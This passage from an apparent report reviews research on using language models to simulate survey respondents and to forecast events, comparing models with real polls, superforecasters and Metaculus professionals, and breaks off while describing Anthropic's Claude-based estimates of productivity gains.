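Morris and Leff wrote their report for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and would lose business if simulations worked. Its reports are still useful because they include prompts, question wording and unfavourable comparisons between its own methods. Academic researchers with nothing to sell have found many of the same errors.

Verasight's basic method is to interview a sample of adults, write a persona for each from demographic and political details, and have a model use each persona to answer the same questions. Both samples then have the same demographic and political mix, so differences in the totals come from the answers.

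*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared answers simulated by OpenAI models with those of 1,500 real adults. On Donald Trump's approval rating, the average error per answer option ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate, ahead of GPT-5, a newer and more expensive model. Even its average error for demographic subgroups was 8 points. For example, 85% of simulated Black respondents disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% of real ones. Subgroup errors like this partly cancel out in the national total.

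A question on housing, which had entered public debate after the model's training data ended, went badly wrong:

| Answer | Real people | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules so that developers can build more homes | 28% | 59% |
| Keep the rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The missing "don't know" answers don't explain the reversal. Among real people who had an opinion, only 39% wanted to limit the rules.

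The 52 questions in the January 2026 test came from other pollsters and researchers and covered a wider range of topics. The average error was 14.5 points, ranging from 12.1 for politics to 23.4 for health care. The questions had about six options each, so the average option attracted about 17% of people, and the average error was nearly as large as that share. Morris and Leff left out questions that let people tick several answers because the results were even worse. The model never selected one option that 40% of real respondents had chosen.

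Verasight then tried to build the best simulation it could in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026). It drew 1,000 profiles from census data and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to predict each one's party, ideology, past vote, finances and news habits. GPT-5.4 then estimated the probability that each simulated respondent would give each answer, instead of choosing a single answer.

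The average error over 16 questions fell to 6.6 points, close to the 7.1 that Aaru reported for its simulation of wealthy investors. Among the 16 questions, the error was 2.1 points for Trump's approval rating and 1.8 for voting intentions for Congress, about what a new poll of 1,000 people would have. But it was 11.0 points for a choice between taxes and spending, and 12.8 for how much people had heard about a recent US military strike in Venezuela.

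The team also tested several improvements that companies in this business promote. Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Combining GPT with Claude made almost no difference, which suggests that the two models share most of their errors. Giving the agents current news made most answers worse, because they treated the national picture in the briefing as an instruction and converged on it. (Asking the model to reason through each agent's profile did help, reducing the error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.)

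Estimates by party were less accurate than the totals, with average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. The estimates for both groups were too close to an even split. This may be partly because Verasight predicted the agents' party, ideology and past vote with separate models, which could create too many Democrats who voted for Trump and too many liberal Republicans.

The prompt also gave GPT-5.4 the rates at which people say "don't know", including 18% to 35% on obscure policies. Any improvement in those answers therefore comes partly from pollsters' existing knowledge of real respondents.

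### Party labels and the order of a profile

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) tested simulated answers to 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a US survey with more than 17,000 respondents. The paper is an unfinished draft. Its abstract mentions 18 models, but its tables list about 30.

The best models, both versions of Claude, matched 72% of individual answers. That sounds good until one considers how many answers a much simpler method would get right. The researchers measured the improvement over always guessing the majority view:

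reduction in error = (errors from guessing the majority view − the model's errors) / errors from guessing the majority view

Claude's score on this measure is 0.346, meaning it made about a third fewer errors than guessing the majority view would have. The score implies that such a guess would have been right about 57% of the time.

The average error in the models' estimates of national support for a policy ranged from 8 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 24 for a small open model. The newer Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 9 points, so a newer model wasn't always more accurate. Every model's typical error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats. The models relied too heavily on the party label in a profile and made little accurate use of other traits.

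A party label helps predict someone's view on abortion, for instance, but Republicans disagree with one another about many policies. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulated answers to the European Social Survey, in which models relied on assumptions about a person's country.

Shor and colleagues also dispute the claim that simulation is especially useful for people whom pollsters rarely reach, but their evidence is less clear than their wording suggests. GPT-3.5's average error was 27 points for Black Republicans, slightly less than the 30 points for all Republicans. However, it identified the majority view among Black Republicans on only half of the issues, compared with 80% for all Republicans. The survey included just 121 Black Republicans, so the benchmark for them is also uncertain. The results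 give no reason to prefer simulation for this group, but they don't show that the group's rarity caused the errors.

In another test, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 people in 100 different orders. The highest and lowest estimates of support differed by 6 to 20 points, depending on the issue, though the standard deviation was only 1 to 4 points. Some of this variation may be random, since 100 runs would differ even if order had no effect. But an analyst who runs only one order can't tell whether the result is one of the extremes.

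### Men, women and an impossible average

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, designed checks that an analyst can run before paying for a large survey. They had nine models rate how harmful 160 claims could be to particular groups, on a six-point scale. The models answered as men, as women and as an average person.

One check needs no human data. If simulated men rate a claim at 2 and simulated women rate it at 4, the model's average for both must lie between 2 and 4, whatever the proportions. The researchers applied this check to 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, and only 12 passed for at least 80% of claims. The check is harsh when simulated men and women give almost identical ratings, because a tiny deviation then counts as a failure. But a model that fails by a wide margin can't be describing one consistent population.

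The other check compares differences between simulated groups with what analysts already know. Men and women should agree that "A circle is round" is harmless, but should differ in how they rate claims about abortion. In the small human sample, women rated abortion claims about 1.8 points higher than men did. The gap was 3.4 points with an early version of GPT-3.5, 0.1 with GPT-4, and tiny and in the opposite direction with GPT-5-mini. None of the nine models passed the full assessment.

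Training GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 of the claims brought its group differences into line with expectations, but its average ratings then fell outside the possible range more often. An analyst who checked only the gap between men and women would have missed this error.

### How a well-informed model can produce a bad poll

Some of these errors can occur even when a model has perfectly accurate information about public opinion. In the invented example below, three groups of equal size answer a question about regulating AI. The model has the true percentages, and the analyst asks for each persona's most likely answer, as Verasight did in its 2025 prompt.

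| Age group | Support | Oppose | Don't know | Answer from every persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 60% | 25% | 15% | Support |
| 35 to 59 | 45% | 35% | 20% | Support |
| 60 and over | 25% | 55% | 20% | Oppose |
| **Real total** | **43%** | **38%** | **18%** | |
| **Simulated total** | **67%** | **33%** | **0%** | |

The simulation overstates support by 24 points. It also removes all disagreement within each age group and widens the gap between the youngest and oldest from 35 points to 100. No simulated respondent answers "don't know", because that isn't the most likely answer for any group.

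Drawing each answer at random from the true percentages would avoid these errors. But models often put too much probability on one answer, so drawing from a model's own probabilities only partly solves the problem.

Tests against real respondents show the same lack of variety. For 27 of the 77 options in the multiple-answer questions that Morris and Leff left out of their main analysis, more than 5% of real people chose the option but fewer than 1% of simulated ones did. Pew Research Center, a US non-profit that polls the public, found that simulations of individual people estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults (Smith and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that the simulations made some answers look almost universal and tended to exaggerate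 differences between demographic groups.

Morris and Leff reach a seemingly opposite conclusion about extreme answers. When they plotted the simulated percentages against the real ones, the slope was 0.82 instead of 1, and they inferred that the model avoids extremes. But the slope alone can't show whether it does, because inaccurate predictions also flatten the slope. If the simulated and real percentages had a correlation of 0.7, a slope of 0.82 would mean that the simulated percentages were about 17% more spread out than the real ones (0.82 / 0.7 = 1.17).

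Models sometimes understate differences between groups rather than exaggerate them. GPT-4 reproduced almost none of the difference between men and women on abortion, and Verasight's 2026 simulation made Democrats and Republicans too similar. An analyst can't correct for exaggeration by shrinking every simulated gap by a fixed amount, because some models or methods may already make the gap too small.

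Simulated people can also be too consistent. Real people often hold views that don't fit together neatly, such as wanting lower taxes and more public spending. A model that bases every answer on the same persona may miss those combinations. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes several studies with this result. In one, a conventional statistical model that reproduces the correlations between answers did as well as the best language models.

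Research summarised in *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) found that models' answers also depend strongly on the order and labels of the options. Correcting for this moved the answers towards an even split, which suggests that some apparent opinions only reflected an option's position on the list. The order of options affects real people's answers too, but not necessarily in the same direction or to the same degree.

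### Two-hour interviews

The best evidence for simulating individuals comes from a study that gave the model much more information about each person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. They then had the model answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US study of attitudes, in the role of each person, and compared its answers with that person's own.

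The result was a relative accuracy of 85%, as *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also reports. This doesn't mean that the agents got 85% of the answers right. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers questioned them again two weeks later and calculated:

relative accuracy = share of answers the agent matches / share of answers the person repeats

If a person repeats 80% of their answers and the agent matches 68%, the relative accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80, or 85%. Dividing by 0.80 is sensible because a model shouldn't be expected to predict people's answers better than they can reproduce them. But an analyst who wants to know how many individual answers the agent gets right needs the 68% figure.

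Agents that had only demographic details reached about 71%, so the interviews helped. Given a persona such as "45-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio", the model has to fill in the rest from what it has learned about Republicans, nurses and Ohio. An interview transcript may show that she distrusts her employer, cares for a disabled brother and once voted for a Democrat. The model can then rely less on stereotypes and give different answers for two people with the same demographic profile.

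The method also loses most of the cost advantage of simulation, because researchers must first recruit and interview real people. It makes more sense for asking an existing sample many further questions than for replacing a survey. More recent tests are less encouraging. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views of the individuals they represented. Pew's simulations had a similar aim. A twin's accuracy may depend on how much its source material reveals about the new question.

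### Asking for the percentages

In *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini directly what percentage of a group would choose each answer to 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study. This is much cheaper than having a model impersonate thousands of people. The direct estimates were also consistently more accurate than tallies of simulated individuals. The size of their errors was easier to predict from the topic and the group, so an analyst would have a better idea of when to distrust them.

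The age-group example suggests one reason for the improvement. A model that has learned that 60% of young people support a policy can give that figure directly, without converting it into a set of individual choices. The format also resembles the training text, because news stories and research reports usually describe public opinion in percentages. Few texts record how one person with a given age, income and party answered a particular survey question.

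In a 2026 test, Verasight asked a language model to research each topic and estimate the national result directly, then moved the simulated respondents' answers halfway towards that estimate. This improved accuracy, especially on difficult questions about recent events.

A direct estimate, such as 60% support for a policy, is also harder to mistake for a survey result than a table of 10,000 simulated people, which looks like data from 10,000 interviews. But a set of percentages can't show whether the people who fear losing their jobs to AI are the same ones who want to regulate it. That requires answers to both questions from the same individuals.

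### Training on real surveys

Another option is to train a model on people's actual answers. *Survey Transfer Learning* (2025) trained a model on one large US election survey, adapted it to another and then predicted answers in a later survey. Its predictions scored from about 0.7 to 0.88 on measures where 1 is perfect. These scores are better than most from persona prompts, but they aren't directly comparable, because the questions differ and this model, like the random forest in the European study, learned from real answers.

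This approach is suited to filling gaps between surveys, for instance when one survey covers voting and another, of the same kinds of people, covers trade. It can't replace the surveys it draws on. It also assumes that traits and opinions are related in roughly the same way from one survey to the next, which is more plausible for party politics than for a technology people are only beginning to use.

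Even ordinary persona prompts sometimes work well. González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, compared simulated answers with 1,482 face-to-face interviews in Chile. On questions about trust in institutions, accuracy exceeded 0.90 for some combinations of model and prompt. It varied widely between questions, however, and was weaker on the state of the economy. Answers about trust may also be easier to predict if most people give similar ones. (Two consultancies funded the work, so commercial interests exist on both sides of this debate.)

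Simulations may be more useful for comparing messages than for measuring opinion. According to *Probable but Not Valid*, language models have predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters. In such an experiment, researchers show different messages to different groups and compare the groups' answers. A simulation that overstates support by ten points under both messages would still get the difference between them right. A campaign could use such a simulation to choose which messages to test on real people.

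### New questions, old opinions

None of these methods removes a model's dependence on the opinions in its training text. Verasight's simulations did best on voting intentions for Congress and Trump's approval rating, which pollsters measure often, and much worse on a new housing proposal and a recent military strike. Simulations are therefore most accurate on questions that real polls have already answered. Shor and colleagues chose a survey from 2021 so that all their models would have training data from the period. Their error rates might well have been higher on current issues.

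As with the Aaru poll, a model that recalls an old result can appear to predict a new one. A fair test therefore needs questions whose results were published after the model's training ended, preferably including some on which opinion has changed.

In *A Technological Construction of Society* (2024), Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands had GPT-4 rate the prestige and social value of 580 occupations and compared its ratings with those of people in the UK. The two sets of ratings were highly correlated, although GPT-4's were higher overall. But they differed substantially for many newer digital jobs and some stigmatised ones.

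People have written about the standing of doctors, judges and cleaners for generations, and opinions of these jobs change slowly. Far less has been written about what the public thinks of people who make a living from online platforms, and some of it is already out of date. A high correlation across 580 occupations can hide errors on newer jobs, because most of the jobs are familiar. If 30 of the 580 were new, GPT-4 could rank all 30 badly and still have a high overall correlation with human opinion, even though an analyst studying how AI changes work would probably care most about those jobs.

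## Model forecasts compared with superforecasters and events

A language model that simulates a poll may be recalling an old one. Forecasts are a cleaner test of its judgement if researchers record them before anybody knows the outcome, because the model can't recall an event that hasn't happened yet. By mid-2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate in such tests as the best human forecasters. But few of the questions resembled ones about AI's long-term effects, such as how many jobs it will eliminate by 2035.

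### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Here are three invented forecasts:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will unemployment be above 5% in March? | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
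| Will the central bank cut interest rates in June? | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Will a certain AI company go public by July? | 10% | Yes | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 |
| **Average** | | | **0.31** |

This forecaster was on the right side of 50% on two of the three questions, but would have scored better (0.25) by answering 50% every time, because the last forecast was confident and wrong. Answering 40% on that question would have brought the average down to 0.16.

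The score also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by forecasting 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by forecasting 100%.

### How ForecastBench compares models with people

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a permanent forecasting contest in which nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and releases new questions every two weeks. Half the questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from forecasting sites and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Software generates the other half from regularly updated data, such as counts of riots in the Philippines or expected US inflation.

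The human benchmark dates from July 2024, when members of the public and 39 superforecasters answered 200 of the questions. (Superforecasters are people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.) Newer models answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts the scores. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

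adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

Suppose the average difficulty is 0.10. A forecaster who scores 0.16 on a hard question with a difficulty of 0.20 gets an adjusted score of 0.06, and one who scores 0.05 on an easy question with a difficulty of 0.04 gets 0.11. The first forecaster has the worse raw score but the better adjusted score, because they did better than expected on a hard question. For market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. For data questions, the institute estimates difficulty statistically from how forecasters performed.

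### From a clear gap to likely parity

Superforecasters were clearly more accurate than leading models and the public in 2024. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists scores, where lower is better, of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the public and 0.122 to 0.136 for leading models. Karger and colleagues estimate that a gap as large as the one between superforecasters and the best model would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

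Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that by October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd. Extending the trend in a straight line, they projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

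The announcement came four months before that date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the leading system, from the company Cassi, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. These results don't prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, because a test with too little data can also fail to find a difference.

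On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first time a named system had done so. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much each improved on the market price:

| | Brier score relative to the market's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

The intervals overlap almost completely, and the human figure is based on only 57 resolved questions. The institute says its results are more consistent with AI and human forecasters being equally accurate than with AI being ahead.

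ForecastBench publishes an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for the public and just over 61 for ordinary models. The systems that match superforecasters search for news, combine several models and review the result, so their accuracy doesn't extend to an ordinary chatbot. Their forecasts are still well short of perfect, because an index of about 69 corresponds to a typical gap of about 31 percentage points between forecast and outcome.

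The index can also change when the forecasts stay the same. Dominus found that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions used to set the scale had become harder.

A new round with superforecasters, planned for autumn 2026, should reduce reliance on these adjustments. According to Harford's mid-October column, the institute was still gathering human forecasts, and it doesn't appear to have published results by early December.

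### Metaculus's professionals and bots

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of an old benchmark by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same months. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions in a tournament for bots, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same with the forecasts of the ten bots that had performed best on the other questions.

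*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each comparison so far. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
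| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring score has a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have been slightly better. The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by wider margins. Individual professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer.

Averaging forecasts from whatever models are available may give a worse forecast than using a single good system. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the ten best.

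### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it would lose business if AI could match them. In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, the company objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI models with a "frozen human baseline". The 2024 forecasters also worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, while the company's teams discuss questions and revise their forecasts.

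The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the benchmark's age is a weakness, but the Metaculus results support the same conclusion without relying on that benchmark. Good Judgment cites Metaculus as reporting that Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin", which was true until 2025 but not in either 2026 season. The point about teamwork still stands. Metaculus also combined separate forecasts instead of letting its professionals deliberate, so neither contest shows that AI matches a team of superforecasters who debate for a month.

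Good Judgment also suspects that the models are copying the market prices in their prompts. Bastani and colleagues had reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying explains much of GPT-4.5's success on market questions, but it can't explain Cassi's. By Dominus's calculation, a forecaster who submitted only the given prices would score about 70.9 on the index for market questions, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6.

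The superforecasters saw market prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. Most forecasters, human or model, fail to improve on the market. Of 527 entries, Dominus found 442 that were significantly less accurate than the market, and none that were demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. His test uses the price on the due date, which is slightly harder to beat than the price forecasters were shown ten days earlier, although he describes them as losing to the earlier price.

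Cassi does use market prices, however. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that when Cassi's forecast differs a lot from the market, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. An earlier version of Cassi scored nearly 0.01 better with this step than without it, which is half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters.

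The other evidence is a Financial Times test, summarised by Good Judgment, of an AI system's forecasts of US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". An earlier Financial Times analysis, cited in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, found that superforecasters were 30% more accurate on such decisions than the market's futures prices in 2024–25.

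This is good evidence of human skill on one subject, but the sample is small because the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year. Good Judgment's main example is the September 2025 rate cut. Superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90% until shortly before the decision. The Brier scores are 0 for the superforecasters and roughly 0.01 for the other two, so this case is weak evidence of who forecasts better in general.

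*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone. The system's forecasts must therefore have contained some information that the price didn't reflect. Good Judgment goes too far when it concludes that an AI anchored to market prices "structurally cannot" resist the market's overreactions.

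### When the model has already read the outcome

The interest-rate test was a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events as if they hadn't happened yet. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) explains that the model may use only information published before the simulated forecast date. For example, a model forecasting the UK's second-quarter growth as of 1 July must not see the official figure released in August.

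This condition is hard to enforce. Developers publish a cut-off date for a model's training text, but Karger and colleagues warn that these dates can be inaccurate and that later stages of training can add newer knowledge. A model with web access may also find an article that was updated after its stated date. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can verify that it has done so.

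Leakage on a minority of questions can make an ordinary forecaster appear better than superforecasters. Suppose a model would average a Brier score of 0.12 without leakage, about the same as the public's in 2024. If it has memorized the outcomes of 30% of the questions and scores 0.01 on those, its average becomes 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.087, which is better than the superforecasters' 0.096.

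An early claim that a model had matched the human crowd had several problems. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the model scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the crowd (lower is better). But the researchers had applied a statistical correction to the model and not to the crowd. Without it, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. An informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result. The model may also have had access to answers because of confusion over its cut-off date and wrongly dated search results.

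Because of leakage, a model trained on text about the past two years of AI progress will look good at "predicting" them, and an analyst could mistake this for an ability to forecast the next two.

### How much of this skill carries over to AI's effects

Neither contest's headline results give a separate score for questions about AI. Metaculus includes such questions, but its 297 spring questions covered 17 subjects, and professionals answered only a third of the questions. That would leave an average of about six per subject for comparing bots with professionals. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for forecasts about AI and employment. It combines an index of US job postings with a worldwide dataset of projected changes in occupations. Only the postings can be used to check forecasts against actual outcomes, because the projections are themselves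 forecasts.

The short time horizons tested so far are a bigger obstacle. ForecastBench's data questions cover periods from seven days to ten years, but the three-year questions from the 2024 round won't resolve until July 2027 and the ten-year questions until 2034. Cassi's leading system entered in May 2026, judging by the date in its name, so its July ranking is based only on outcomes from a period of about ten weeks. The system may forecast 2035 just as well, but its ranking isn't evidence that it does.

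Questions about AI's effects also rarely have a market price to start from. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its own basic models on the same market questions with and without the price in the prompt. Dominus reports a median index of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 that answering 50% every time would score. These models had no access to news, so a system that does its own research should do better. An analyst who asks a chatbot about jobs in 2035 without giving it any evidence is closer to the test with neither prices nor news.

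Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested models on events that are rare in real data in *ForecastBench-Sim*. They paused computer simulations, described the situation to 24 models and asked what would happen next. They then ran each simulation 1,000 times from the same point to find the true probabilities. Since the simulated worlds were new, no model could have read about them.

In a city-building game, every model overestimated rare events. These events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. In a strategy game where civilisations grow over time, the models underestimated outcomes. At the longest horizon, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th-percentile forecasts 56% of the time, when they should do so no more than 25% of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical measles cases. When yes-or-no questions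 about the strategy game had no clear favourite, using the average result from other games as the forecast beat all 24 models.

Lee and colleagues tested the models on games, not labour markets, and used the lowest reasoning settings where they could. The errors are still relevant because a model could exaggerate the chance of a sudden collapse in employment while underestimating how far steady growth in AI use will go, and no single correction would fix both. Forecasters also have no set of other economies that have already been through the same change from which to take an average.

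Forecasters have a mixed record on AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that leading human and AI forecasters underestimate this progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, that year. AI solved one, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.90. One such miss could be bad luck, and forecasts of test results have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people's median forecasts with the scores AI reached. The forecasts were almost exactly right on very hard mathematics (40% forecast, 40.7% achieved), but too low on computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% achieved) and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

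The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark on ForecastBench by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Five months later, AI had likely matched the benchmark. The panel's forecasts were for beating it, so they may yet prove right, but so far the linear extrapolation that Bastani and colleagues made in 2025 has been more accurate. LEAP would also be a good comparison for language models' forecasts, but nobody appears to have published model forecasts on the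 same questions and scored both against events.

Forecasters who underestimate how quickly AI will improve could still overestimate how quickly it will affect employment. In Denmark, workers adopted chatbots quickly, but two years later their earnings and hours had hardly changed.

Agreement between forecasters can't settle long-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two commercial systems for the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. All three may be right, or they may share a wrong assumption about medical progress. The two systems also gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, with computer checks on data centres. The blogger, who wants such a treaty, rejected these forecasts because the question was too far from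 those on which the systems had been tested. He admits that rejecting them looks bad, but he is right that the systems haven't been tested on questions like this.

Legislators usually want a conditional forecast, such as how a tax on robots would affect employment. Alexander reports that models were significantly worse at conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues told models one true fact about the future and asked them to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models usually revised in the right direction but by the wrong amount. On average, the new information didn't make the forecasts more accurate.

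An accurate conditional forecast can also mislead readers about a policy's effect. Suppose legislators are more likely to pass a robot tax when unemployment is already rising. The forecast "if the tax passes, unemployment will be higher" may then be true even if the tax saves jobs.

### Turning "jobs lost to AI" into questions with answers

Models do best on questions like ForecastBench's data questions, which can be answered from a published data series within months. In July 2026, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in the early results for these questions. An analyst can use this strength by breaking a ten-year claim into questions of this kind.

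Answers to "How many jobs will be lost to AI in ten years?" can't be scored even after ten years, because employment statistics count jobs but don't record why one disappeared. The question also leaves open whether a job counts as lost if the worker moves to another one, or if an employer never fills a vacancy. The Senate staff's figure of 97 million has the same problems, and its forecast date is still far off.

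Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* uses a better approach. It asks people to predict official US employment figures for fixed dates, so anyone can later check how far off the forecasts were. The median forecast is growth of 1% by 2027, followed by falls of 0.5% by 2030 and 4% by 2035. These forecasts cover changes in total employment from any cause, so they don't isolate AI's effect.

Shorter questions could test separate links in the argument that AI will eliminate jobs:

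| Part of the argument | A question that can be scored |
|---|---|
| Workers adopt AI | Will at least 20% of US workers use AI daily in May 2027, up from 15% in May 2026, according to the same survey? |
| Employers hire less | Will postings for accountants fall by more than all job postings between January and June 2027, on a named index? |
| New workers suffer first | Will the unemployment rate for recent graduates be at least one point higher in June 2027 than in June 2026? |
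| Exposed jobs shrink | Will the official count of customer service representatives for May 2027 be at least 5% below the count for May 2026? |
| AI is a plausible cause | Over the same year, will employment grow more slowly in the ten most exposed occupations than in the ten least exposed, on a list published in advance? |

Each question needs a named source, a date, a threshold and a rule for handling later revisions to the source's figures. The question in the last row is the most closely related to AI, but a yes wouldn't prove that AI was responsible, since remote work or interest rates could produce the same result.

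The analyst should save the model's answers before the period begins and later compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's trend continues. If the rule's Brier score is 0.13 and the model's is 0.11, the model's error is about 15% lower. Five questions are far too few to show that this difference reflects skill. Adding fifty more occupations would help less than it seems, because one recession could change all the outcomes at once. A useful record needs to cover several years and a variety of questions.

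The questions also have to help show which of the competing views is right. When the Metaculus hub opened, its forecasters expected total employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of about 3%, according to Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. Employment could grow slightly in 2027 under either view, so that year's total will hardly help to choose between them. The same forecasters expected the most exposed occupations to shrink by 17.2% by 2035 and the least exposed to grow by 4.6%. At a steady pace, that gap would widen by about two percentage points a year. A yearly question about the gap would begin to test their view long before 2035, though the early differences may be hard to detect if most of the change comes late.

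## When a model judges the effects of AI

Analysts have no record of how long a finished task would have taken without AI, so Anthropic had Claude estimate it. They can't check these estimates the way they can eventually check an employment forecast against official counts. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports that Claude cuts the time people need for a task by about 80%. It calculates that current AI models could raise annual US labour productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points for a decade, roughly doubling the recent rate. Both figures depend on Claude's judgement of its own conversations.

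### From a conversation to national growth

Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer service, and had Claude estimate how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work in each one and how many minutes the user spent on it with Claude. Claude's estimates of the professional's time averaged 1.4 hours. In one extreme case, Claude estimated that users had finished 4.5 hours of curriculum planning in 11 minutes.

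The researchers matched the conversations to O\*NET tasks and took the median estimate for each task. Claude then estimated how workers in each occupation divide their week, for example that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. The researchers combined these answers with official data on wages and employment:

productivity gain = sum over all tasks of (occupation's share of US wages × task's share of working time × ln(time without AI / time with AI))

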